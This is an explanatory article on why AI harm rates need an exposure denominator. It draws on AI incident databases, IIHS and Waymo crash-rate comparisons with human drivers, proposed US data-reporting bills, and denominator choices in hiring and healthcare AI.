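# Crashes per mile and the missing exposure denominator for AI harms

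## What a harm rate needs, and why AI incident counts do not supply it

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened. In road safety, analysts divide crashes by miles driven, which lets them compare a busy year with a quiet one, or a fleet of driverless taxis with human drivers in the same city. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also translate documents, write software, answer medical questions and screen job applicants, but for most of this work nobody can calculate the harm rates needed to tell whether they do it more safely than people. Several organisations count reported harms, but the amount of use that produced those harms is mostly unknown. The rate at which people cause the same harms when they do the work themselves is often unknown too.

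The count of harmful events is the numerator, N. The amount of activity is the exposure, E, which serves as the denominator; it might be miles, conversations or translated pages. Then:

harm rate = N / E

The human baseline is the harm rate of people who do the same work under the same conditions, provided that someone counts their harms in the same way. Dividing one rate by the other gives the rate ratio:

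rate ratio = harm rate of the AI system / human baseline

A value below 1 means that the AI system causes fewer harms per unit of exposure than people do.

In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI system to translate some of its patient leaflets and staff translators for the rest. A reviewer finds 12 dangerous errors in 40,000 leaflets from the AI system and 9 in 15,000 from the translators. The AI system has more recorded errors, but its harm rate is 0.3 per 1,000 leaflets against a human baseline of 0.6, which gives a rate ratio of 0.5. That ratio would be misleading if the translators got the harder leaflets, such as those with dosage tables or in rare languages, because the baseline would describe different work. It would also be misleading if the reviewer read the AI system's output less carefully, because the two error counts would not be comparable.

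### Small counts and zero counts

Counts as small as twelve and nine also vary a lot by chance, relative to their size. If harms occur independently and at a steady underlying rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the typical scatter is the square root of the expected count. We can use this distribution to calculate a 95% interval, a range built by a method that captures the true expected count in at least 95 of 100 repetitions. The interval is about 6 to 21 for 12 observed events and about 4 to 17 for 9. For a single event it is 0.03 to 5.6, while for a hundred events it is 81 to 122, which is much narrower relative to the count.

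The rate ratio is uncertain because both counts are. On a logarithmic scale its standard error is roughly √(1/12 + 1/9), or 0.44, which puts the 95% interval around 0.5 at about 0.2 to 1.2. So the hospital group has some reason to prefer the AI system, but no proof that it is safer. The 55,000 leaflets narrow the interval less than one might expect, because the precision of the ratio depends on the number of harms found.

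A count of zero harms still gives an upper bound on the harm rate. If each trial has probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n when p is small, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer that runs 1,000 test conversations without a harmful one has shown only that the harm rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. At a million conversations a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 3,000 harmful conversations daily. To support a claim of less than one harm in 100,000 conversations, the developer would need about 300,000 independent trials with no harm, and a reviewer able to spot any harm that did occur.

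### What the incident databases count

The public figures on AI harm come mostly from incident databases, which collect reports of harm, largely from news stories, but do not record total use. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs and which opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone may submit a report. Human editors then decide whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*), and they group all reports of the same event under one incident number. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), or about four per numbered incident.

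The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the other main tracker, which is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those that relate to AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to actual harm, and hazards, where it could plausibly lead to harm. The larger model then classifies the individual articles as well, and the monitor keeps the majority label. Another model merges entries that seem to describe the same event.

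Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, is the usual reference for annual totals. It takes its main series from the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, after a decade in which the annual number stayed under 100 until 2022. The report also gives figures for the OECD monitor, which peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. The OECD monitor recorded more incidents that January than the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025. Since both cover the same world, most of the gap must come from how they collect incidents.

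No full-year total for 2026 exists yet, but the AI Incident Database has been growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review by one of the database's editors (Atherton, 2026), listed 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026, 109 for February to April, and 148 for May to July. The database's *Large language model developers* page shows that entry numbers had reached at least 1836 by late November, about 218 beyond the July cut-off. These figures are not comparable with the 362, because they count entries by the date an editor added them, and many concern events from earlier years. The 362 may also change, since the editors are still adding incidents from past years.

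Entries also don't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. Some systems fail in the same way repeatedly, and editors cannot write up each repetition, so *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed filing repeats as "variants" of the first known case. Entry 1585 covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, and entry 1824 covers a romance scam in Taiwan with more than 20,000 alleged victims. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes an estimate that the chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which is several times the total number of entries in the database.

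The OECD's automated list, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, has the opposite problem, because some of its entries involve no harm. In early December 2026 it held about 19,533 incidents and hazards. Those dated 1 December include a warning about cyber risk from Denmark's central bank, filed as a hazard, and two incident entries that appear to describe the same breach of Canadian government networks. One of the two also covers a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

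### Why a rising count has no single reading

Let q be the share of harms that somebody notices, a journalist covers and a database records. Then:

reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × q

Reported incidents can double because systems became twice as harmful per use, people used unchanged systems twice as much, investigators became twice as good at finding harms, or newspapers ran twice as many of the stories that reached them. A combination of smaller changes could also double the count. The AI Incident Database count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If the share of harms that were recorded held steady and use grew by more than 55%, the harm rate fell.

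There is good evidence that q varies. While following up reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press, working backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 entries in that quarter's batch concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The search could have produced this cluster without any surge in deception there, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Atherton also told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI, and that reporting worldwide captures only a fraction of the harms people experience.

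Incident counts very probably understate the total, by an unknown and changing amount, so a rise in them cannot establish a trend in harm. Even a true rise in total harm would not determine the harm per use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) nonetheless describes the rise from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 and then 362 as accelerating documented harm. It regards the totals as severe underestimates and takes the trend as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work.

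The OECD makes a more reassuring comparison on the front page of its monitor, where it says incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, by their proportion of coverage. Using shares corrects for the growth in writing about AI, but news volume is a poor proxy for exposure to AI, which nobody can observe. A wave of product launches or a stock-market scare adds thousands of AI articles and lowers the share of incidents without making anything safer.

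Surveys do have a proper denominator, but it is the number of organisations rather than the number of uses. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, while the database count rose by 55%. Among the affected organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Turning either result into a harm rate would require knowing how much more these organisations used AI in the second year.

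Incident databases cannot easily collect exposure data themselves. Paeth and colleagues report that their editors often cannot find out how many people a single incident harmed or exposed, let alone how many used the system without trouble, and they expect such gaps to persist even where the law requires reporting. Companies hold much of the missing information but have a reason to withhold it. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company that records the harms its product causes is creating documents that plaintiffs can obtain in court. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped for a network of companies and governments sharing such records, but concedes that after eight years it has not materialised as hoped. The reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 cover only the most serious cases.

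### Harms that break the conditions for a rate

Better records would help with harms that resemble crashes. Other harms fail one of the conditions that a rate depends on.

Diffuse harm is spread across many people and leaves no single event to record. Atherton's roundup includes an allegation that fuel-pricing software let petrol stations in California coordinate higher prices. If it is true, each driver lost a little at every fill-up, but nobody would think of any one purchase as an incident. This kind of harm therefore doesn't provide the separate events that a rate needs in its numerator.

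Informational harm works through what people read, believe or decide. Paeth and colleagues discuss a case in which YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed election-fraud content disproportionately to users who already doubted the election. They find it unclear whether the people shown the videos count as directly harmed, but they see considerable danger to society if polarisation is itself a harm. YouTube could log every recommendation, but there is no test for which ones were harmful.

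A harm rate divides the harms in a period by the exposure in that period, so it can miss delayed harm, which appears long after the use that caused it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families, some of whom fell into severe financial difficulty and lost children to foster care. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody can say precisely when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm ended. A rate calculated after the first year would have included many decisions but few of their consequences.

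The interval for a small count and the rule of three both assume that events are independent, but harms that share a cause are correlated. When an earthquake struck southern Turkey in February 2023, Google's Android alert system reportedly underestimated it and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people, according to an entry in Atherton's roundup. Counting the missing warnings as millions of separate failures would make the resulting rate look far more precise than it is, because they all stem from one misjudged earthquake.

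Some researchers hold that analysts can build harm rates from usage data, because the companies that run AI systems log conversations and can search them for signs of harm. Others argue that diffuse and informational harms do not fit a rate, however complete the logs, and call for other kinds of evidence. A third group proposes giving AI systems and people the same task and comparing their errors directly, so that the study design supplies both the exposure and the human baseline.

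## How driverless cars are compared with human drivers, and what is disputed

Driverless taxis have the best-documented harm rate of any AI system. A crash is a distinct event that companies must report to a federal regulator, and American police forces and highway agencies have long counted human drivers' crashes and miles. Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, a robotaxi subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. But the records for driverless cars and human drivers differ in what they include, and researchers have to decide which crashes to count and which human driving to compare them with.

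### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

The fullest outside comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American motor insurers fund. It starts with the crash reports that operators of driverless cars filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, for July 2021 to December 2024. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report a crash if the automation was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact, so one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. A human driver probably wouldn't report that. Police records of human crashes typically start at $1,000 of damage ($300 in Arizona), and drivers fail to report many crashes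 above that threshold.

The researchers first removed duplicates, since companies file updates and two firms sometimes report the same crash. That cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also dropped two with no usable description, which left 736.

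They then read every description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed, but judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. The answer was yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. The researchers included the maybes, which makes the driverless cars look worse, and counted 159 crashes, or 22% of the 736 incidents.

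Waymo cars were in 89 of these crashes, cars from its former rival Cruise in 50, and cars from Zoox and other companies in 20. A rate also needs miles, and as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, only Waymo publishes them. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, but nobody outside the company can say whether that was a lot for the distance its cars drove. Waymo publishes only the miles its cars drive with nobody in the driver's seat, so the researchers also had to leave out 25 Waymo crashes that happened under human supervision. The remaining 64 crashes give:

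Waymo: 64 / 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

The rate ratio is 0.32, or 68% fewer crashes per mile. For a count of 64, the Poisson interval runs from about 49 to 82. This corresponds to 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles and a rate ratio between 0.24 and 0.40. The human count is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty.

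The judgement about what people would report matters far more than this interval. The 736 incidents include 372 with a driverless Waymo. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite yeses would give 0.5. Neither figure is a fair comparison, but the spread shows how much the rate depends on how the researchers read the descriptions. Waymo would match the human rate if about 203 of its incidents counted, which would mean the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 they ruled out.

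Errors on that scale look unlikely. Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against the reports, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the incidents coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". If the 16% figure also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, adding back every "no" incident with police involvement would raise their rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

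### The city results

The pooled figure covers four cities with very different amounts of evidence. The intervals below are calculated from the crash counts, with the human rate treated as known.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16–0.34) |
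| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42–0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11–0.63) |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.13–3.7) |

Austin is the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, by 3% in the paper and 4% in the IIHS press release (the difference is due to rounding). Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 on average over the same distance. With so few crashes, the result is compatible with a Waymo crash rate anywhere from one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate.

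Pooling the four cities could also mislead if Waymo did most of its driving where people crash least. San Francisco has the lowest human crash rate of the four, and Waymo drove 32% of its miles there, compared with 12% for human drivers. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles in that city gives 192 expected crashes instead of 203, which lowers the reduction from 68% to 67%.

The human mileage is also an estimate, and it changed oddly between 2023 and 2024. The official figure for Phoenix fell by 18% while crashes barely changed, so the human crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55. In San Francisco the mileage rose by 29% and the human rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, and found that these shifts made no substantive difference to their overall conclusions. They do affect the result for San Francisco when it is analysed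 separately. Matching Waymo's miles to the human rate for each year gives a reduction of 27%, whereas assuming that the 2023 human rate held through 2024 gives 43%.

### Waymo's own analysis and the thinning of evidence

Waymo publishes a larger comparison covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It uses the same federal crash reports but focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which are easier to identify in both sets of records than minor damage. The human baseline comes from state police records and official mileage for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police, and weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

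The unit is the crashed vehicle, because counting crashes would bias the comparison against robotaxis. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet has crashed at the same rate as each of those drivers, but it would appear twice as dangerous if the human baseline counted crashes. The United States had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

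Waymo reports its results as percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided. The counts behind them are easy to recover:

expected crashes = crashes avoided / reduction

observed crashes = expected crashes − crashes avoided

For injury crashes, with 841 avoided at 82.12%, this gives 1,024 expected and 183 observed. The other outcomes follow in the same way.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Reduction (95% interval) |
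|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The largest reduction, 95%, is based on only three serious crashes. A drop from 58 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the evidence of some benefit is strong, but two more serious crashes would have lowered the reduction to 91%. Whether a crash counts as serious depends on the police report, and when Waymo cannot obtain the report in time, it marks the case as unknown, so three may be an undercount.

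The evidence is even thinner within single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. For injuries of any kind, the Atlanta sample is large enough to show a clear difference.

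Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan whose comment Waymo (2026) published with an earlier update, thinks the mileage is sufficient for direct comparisons and that the consistency between cities supports the conclusions. That seems right for injuries and airbag deployments, but it does not extend to deaths.

### Deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In 2013, the US had 1.09 crash deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that.

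Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% lower death rate would take 5 billion miles. The paper objects that this and similar estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes, it proposes a method based on the upper confidence limit of the fatal crash rate. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles figure, which comes from the rule of three and does not rely on the normal distribution.

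The American death rate is close to where it was. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts it at 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, and NHTSA's estimate for the first quarter of 2026 is 0.99. The RAND test would require 272 million miles without a death at the 2025 rate and 303 million at the first-quarter 2026 rate. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, which would almost have met the test at the 2025 rate if there had been no deaths.

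At least two fatal crashes involved a Waymo. On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a speeding SUV hit the line of stopped cars, killing one person and injuring five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*. By Waymo's definitions, both should be among its three crashes with serious injury or death.

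The national death rate is the wrong baseline for these two crashes because it counts deaths and includes freeways, whereas Waymo's record counts its vehicles' involvement in fatal crashes on city streets. The IIHS data are a closer match, with 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Having two instead of six gives a rate ratio of 0.33, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.2. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time.

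So the record on deaths leans in Waymo's favour but is not conclusive. With two fatal crashes, the interval would fall below 1 at about 330 million miles, and with three, at about 400 million. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison, and the crash happened after the comparison's June cut-off.

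Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it considers the mileage too small for one. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can show that the software avoids known kinds of fatal crash, but they cannot reveal a kind that only driverless cars would have.

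### Unreported crashes and the choice of streets

To account for unreported human crashes, Waymo adds an estimate of them to the human total, while IIHS removes driverless crashes that a person would not have reported. Waymo concedes that underreporting may differ from place to place, so a national correction could be wrong for its cities. Without any correction, the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's estimated reduction would fall from 82% to 74%, so underreporting cannot account for most of the gap.

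IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that the IIHS results validate its own earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which found 79% fewer. The agreement lends some support to both estimates, although both studies take the driverless mileage from Waymo. The similar totals also obscure a large difference between the studies' human baselines for one city.

In Phoenix, Waymo's baseline is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS baseline is 1.33. Without its correction for underreporting, Waymo's baseline would also be 1.33. In Los Angeles, removing the correction lowers Waymo's baseline from 2.49 to 1.69, close to the IIHS figure of 1.73. In San Francisco, however, it lowers Waymo's baseline from 6.71 to 4.56, still far above the IIHS figure of 1.27. The two analyses cover different years, but the main reason for the San Francisco gap is probably geography.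 IIHS used the entire urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate, while Waymo weights its baseline towards the dense streets where its cars drive most.

Waymo's approach is closer to a comparison of like with like, but it makes the San Francisco result depend on a model of how crash risk varies across the city. Pairing the less favourable figure from each analysis tests how much this matters. Waymo reports an injury crash rate of 0.67 per million miles in the Bay Area, while IIHS calculated 0.31. Waymo's figure is higher because it includes alleged injuries that would never have reached the police. It is still 47% below the low IIHS baseline for human drivers, though that is only about half the 90% reduction that Waymo reports there.

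Speed is harder to adjust for. Neither analysis includes freeways, which account for 22% of the human crashes in the police data for those cities. On the remaining roads, 48% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. This suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets but doesn't prove it, because nobody has human mileage broken down by speed limit. Waymo's geographic weighting accounts for part of the difference, since both sets of drivers face the same streets in a given district. But it can't separate a fast avenue from the side street next to it, and it can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage is an annual average.

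### Empty cars and average drivers

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, while robotaxis often travel empty between passengers. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty car. Property damage was the only harm in 81% of the empty-car crashes, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board.

Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seat is occupied. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes supports Waymo's argument. A rough calculation from the IIHS data also suggests that empty cars explain some of Waymo's advantage but not most of it. Waymo had 21 crashes with a known or possible injury. If the empty cars' crashes had been as harmful as the others, there would have been about 29, and the reduction in such crashes would have been 66% instead of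 75%.

Empty miles are another problem, because they count as exposure but carry no passengers. If a service drives two miles in total for every mile with a passenger, its crash rate per passenger mile is twice its published rate. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer people at risk benefits the population, but warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse that benefit.

Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by over 80% before crashes rose overall, which it considers unrealistic. The threshold depends on what the new miles replace. At a rate ratio of 0.18, a robotaxi could drive 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased, so Waymo could have given a higher figure. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, every mile of the trip adds some crash risk.

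The other question is which human drivers to include. The average in both analyses includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues regard comparisons with actual driving and with good driving as equally legitimate, and note that beating the average does not by itself make a system safe. The comparison with actual driving shows how total crashes change when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A sober, attentive driver who wants to know whether taking a robotaxi is safer than driving needs the comparison with good driving.

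In simulations, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. It cannot calculate a crash rate for real drivers of this kind because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. One can still set a limit on how much using these drivers as the benchmark would change the comparison. If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all crashes while driving almost none of the miles, the attentive driver's crash rate would be half the average, and Waymo's rate ratio for injury crashes would rise from 0.18 to 0.36.

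Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles. The reduction was 90% when they compared Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so better vehicles explain very little of the difference.

### Fault, and being hit from behind

All of these rates count crashes regardless of who caused them. The human baseline includes crashes in which someone else hit a careful driver, so removing blameless crashes from only one side would make the comparison meaningless. Counting them can still seem unfair to Waymo, whose cars were standing still in 28 of the 64 IIHS crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* also describes a review of 78 crashes that caused an injury or deployed an airbag, many of which involved serious mistakes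 by other drivers.

Counting all crashes also tests the common suspicion that robotaxis brake so abruptly or stop so oddly that other drivers hit them. If so, they should be hit from behind more often than other cars. Teoh and colleagues found 13 two-vehicle crashes in which a car ran into the back of a Waymo, 40% fewer per mile than for human drivers, with an interval for the rate ratio from 0.35 to 1.03. Waymo's cars hit the car in front only twice, a reduction of 91%. The data show no sign that Waymo's cars attract rear-end collisions, but the improvement is much smaller where the other driver has control. In Waymo's larger data set, 88 of the 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear and only 15 were at intersections, where at the human rate there would have been 404.

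### Blocked streets and late ambulances

A stopped robotaxi can cause harm without hitting anything. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) lists recent incidents in which Waymo cars delayed emergency crews, made large traffic jams worse and drove through construction zones. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) traces the city's complaints to traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during a power cut. According to Smart Cities Dive, the power cut knocked out traffic signals across an area of the city, and some cars stopped and blocked the road.

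When asked about stopped cars, Waymo says its data include any collision with one. The data don't include harm to a patient when a stopped car delays an ambulance, because there is no crash to report. Stoppages also tend to come in clusters, since the same fault can affect a whole fleet.

Even with a full list of stoppages, miles would be a poor denominator. A fleet could halve its rate of blocked fire engines per mile by doubling its total mileage with extra driving in quiet suburbs, without getting any better at keeping clear of fire crews. It would be more suitable to measure exposure by encounters with emergency crews and harm by minutes of delay. Human drivers certainly block ambulances too, but there is no human baseline for either measure. The crash results therefore do not show whether robotaxis obstruct emergency services more than human drivers do.

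Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that supporters expect the bill to set national standards for keeping autonomous vehicles out of the way of emergency operations.

### Why crashes need not rise in proportion to miles

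Dividing by miles works best if twice the driving brings twice the crashes. Ezra Hauer, a Canadian road-safety researcher, argued in *On Exposure and Accident Rate* (1995) that this is often untrue, and that a lower crash rate is therefore no proof of a safer road. Traffic engineers commonly describe the relationship with a curve:

crashes = a × Eᵇ

crash rate = a × Eᵇ⁻¹

Here E is the amount of traffic, a reflects how dangerous the road is, and b describes how crashes respond to traffic. If b is 1, crashes rise in proportion to traffic and the crash rate stays constant. If b is 0.8, doubling the traffic multiplies crashes by 1.74, and the rate falls by 13% without any improvement to the road. Congestion can produce this pattern by slowing traffic down. Collisions between vehicles can instead rise faster than traffic, because the number of possible encounters grows faster than the number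 of cars.

Hauer's point matters little when both groups of drivers are compared on the same streets at the same times, because they meet the same traffic. It matters more when they drive in different places, which is a reason to prefer Waymo's local weighting to a baseline for the whole urban area. It also makes trends harder to interpret. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while its driving grew from 9 to 40 million miles. The drop could be chance, since there were only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second. If it was real, better software might have caused it, but so might a shift towards easier streets or quieter hours.

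Multiplying the current crash rate of driverless cars by the miles they will drive in future may overestimate or underestimate their crashes. In 2024 Waymo drove about one mile for every 2,100 that people drove in the urban areas IIHS studied, so a rate from that year describes a few driverless cars among human drivers. With far more driverless cars on the road, traffic volumes would change and these cars would meet each other more often.

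### A denominator that companies may withhold

All of these calculations depend on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but it states that they need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, and that it has not adjusted its crash counts for exposure. It set up the reporting order to find defects and remove unsafe vehicles from the road, and individual reports are often enough for that.

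The *AV Safety Data Act* (2025), another of Mullin's bills, would also require companies subject to the general order to report the denominator. Every month they would report their miles on public roads, broken down by vehicle model, major software version, county, freeway or other road, and whether anyone was in the car. They would also report each unplanned stoppage, how long it lasted, and whether it interfered with emergency crews, public transport or roadworks. NHTSA would have to publish the data and could not weaken the rules for ten years.

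These figures would let researchers calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, separate empty cars from occupied ones and check whether a new software version had raised the crash rate. The bill would not supply human mileage by speed limit, hour or sobriety, so disputes about the baseline would continue. Mullin introduced it on 14 July 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced a Senate version on 29 January 2026.

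Neither version appears to have moved beyond introduction. The *autonomous vehicle safety data act* page from Rep. Mullin's office still describes what the bill would do. The rival *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) would create a national repository for crash data as part of a wider set of rules for automated vehicles. In June 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the Energy and Commerce Committee had passed part of its section of a large transport bill without any major provisions on automated vehicles. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

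## The view that AI harm rates can be built from usage data

Waymo has a crash rate because it publishes the miles its cars drive. Most AI companies publish nothing comparable, and on one view that is the main reason their products have no harm rates. The companies know how often people use their systems. If they released that information, or regulators demanded it, analysts could divide harms by use as they divide crashes by miles.

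*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) makes this case most directly. Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Each possible cause of a rising incident count calls for a different policy, and a regulator who has only the count cannot tell which to choose. Santoro argues that driving shows the problem can be solved. The example slightly overstates the case, because Waymo publishes its mileage by choice.

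AI is used almost everywhere in hiring, but the number of hiring decisions it shapes, which is the denominator a discrimination rate would need, is unknown. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, and that over 90% of employers with such systems rely on them for the first cut of candidates. These percentages count employers, so a firm that screens 300 applicants a year has the same weight as one that screens 300,000. Employers do not have to disclose when they use AI in a decision, vendors do not report volumes, and no regulator tracks them. The documented complaints, most prominently the litigation against the software company Workday, could come from systems that discriminate rarely across a vast number of applications or from systems that discriminate routinely.

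### One set of harms, three rates

Healthcare has better records than hiring, because hospitals already track adverse events and document clinical decisions. But Santoro finds no major regulator with a method for turning the counts into rates, and sees three plausible denominators. The first is model outputs, which include every prediction, score or alert, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is AI-assisted decisions, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third is patient encounters in which an AI system was active in any way.

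Suppose a hospital traces 60 patient harms to its AI system in one year and 72 in the next. Between the two years, the vendor updates the software to recalculate each patient's risk score more often.

| Denominator | Year 1 | Harms per 1,000 | Year 2 | Harms per 1,000 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 0.03 | 4,000,000 | 0.018 | −40% |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 1.2 | 60,000 | 1.2 | none |
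| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 3.0 | 20,000 | 3.6 | +20% |

The same harms yield three rates that differ by a factor of 100 in the first year, and by the second year not all of them show the system getting safer. A vendor could truthfully report the 40% improvement, although the extra risk scores helped nobody. Santoro thinks each denominator also implies a different view of who is responsible. Roughly, counting outputs focuses on the developer, counting decisions brings in the clinician, and counting encounters makes the hospital answerable for the whole arrangement.

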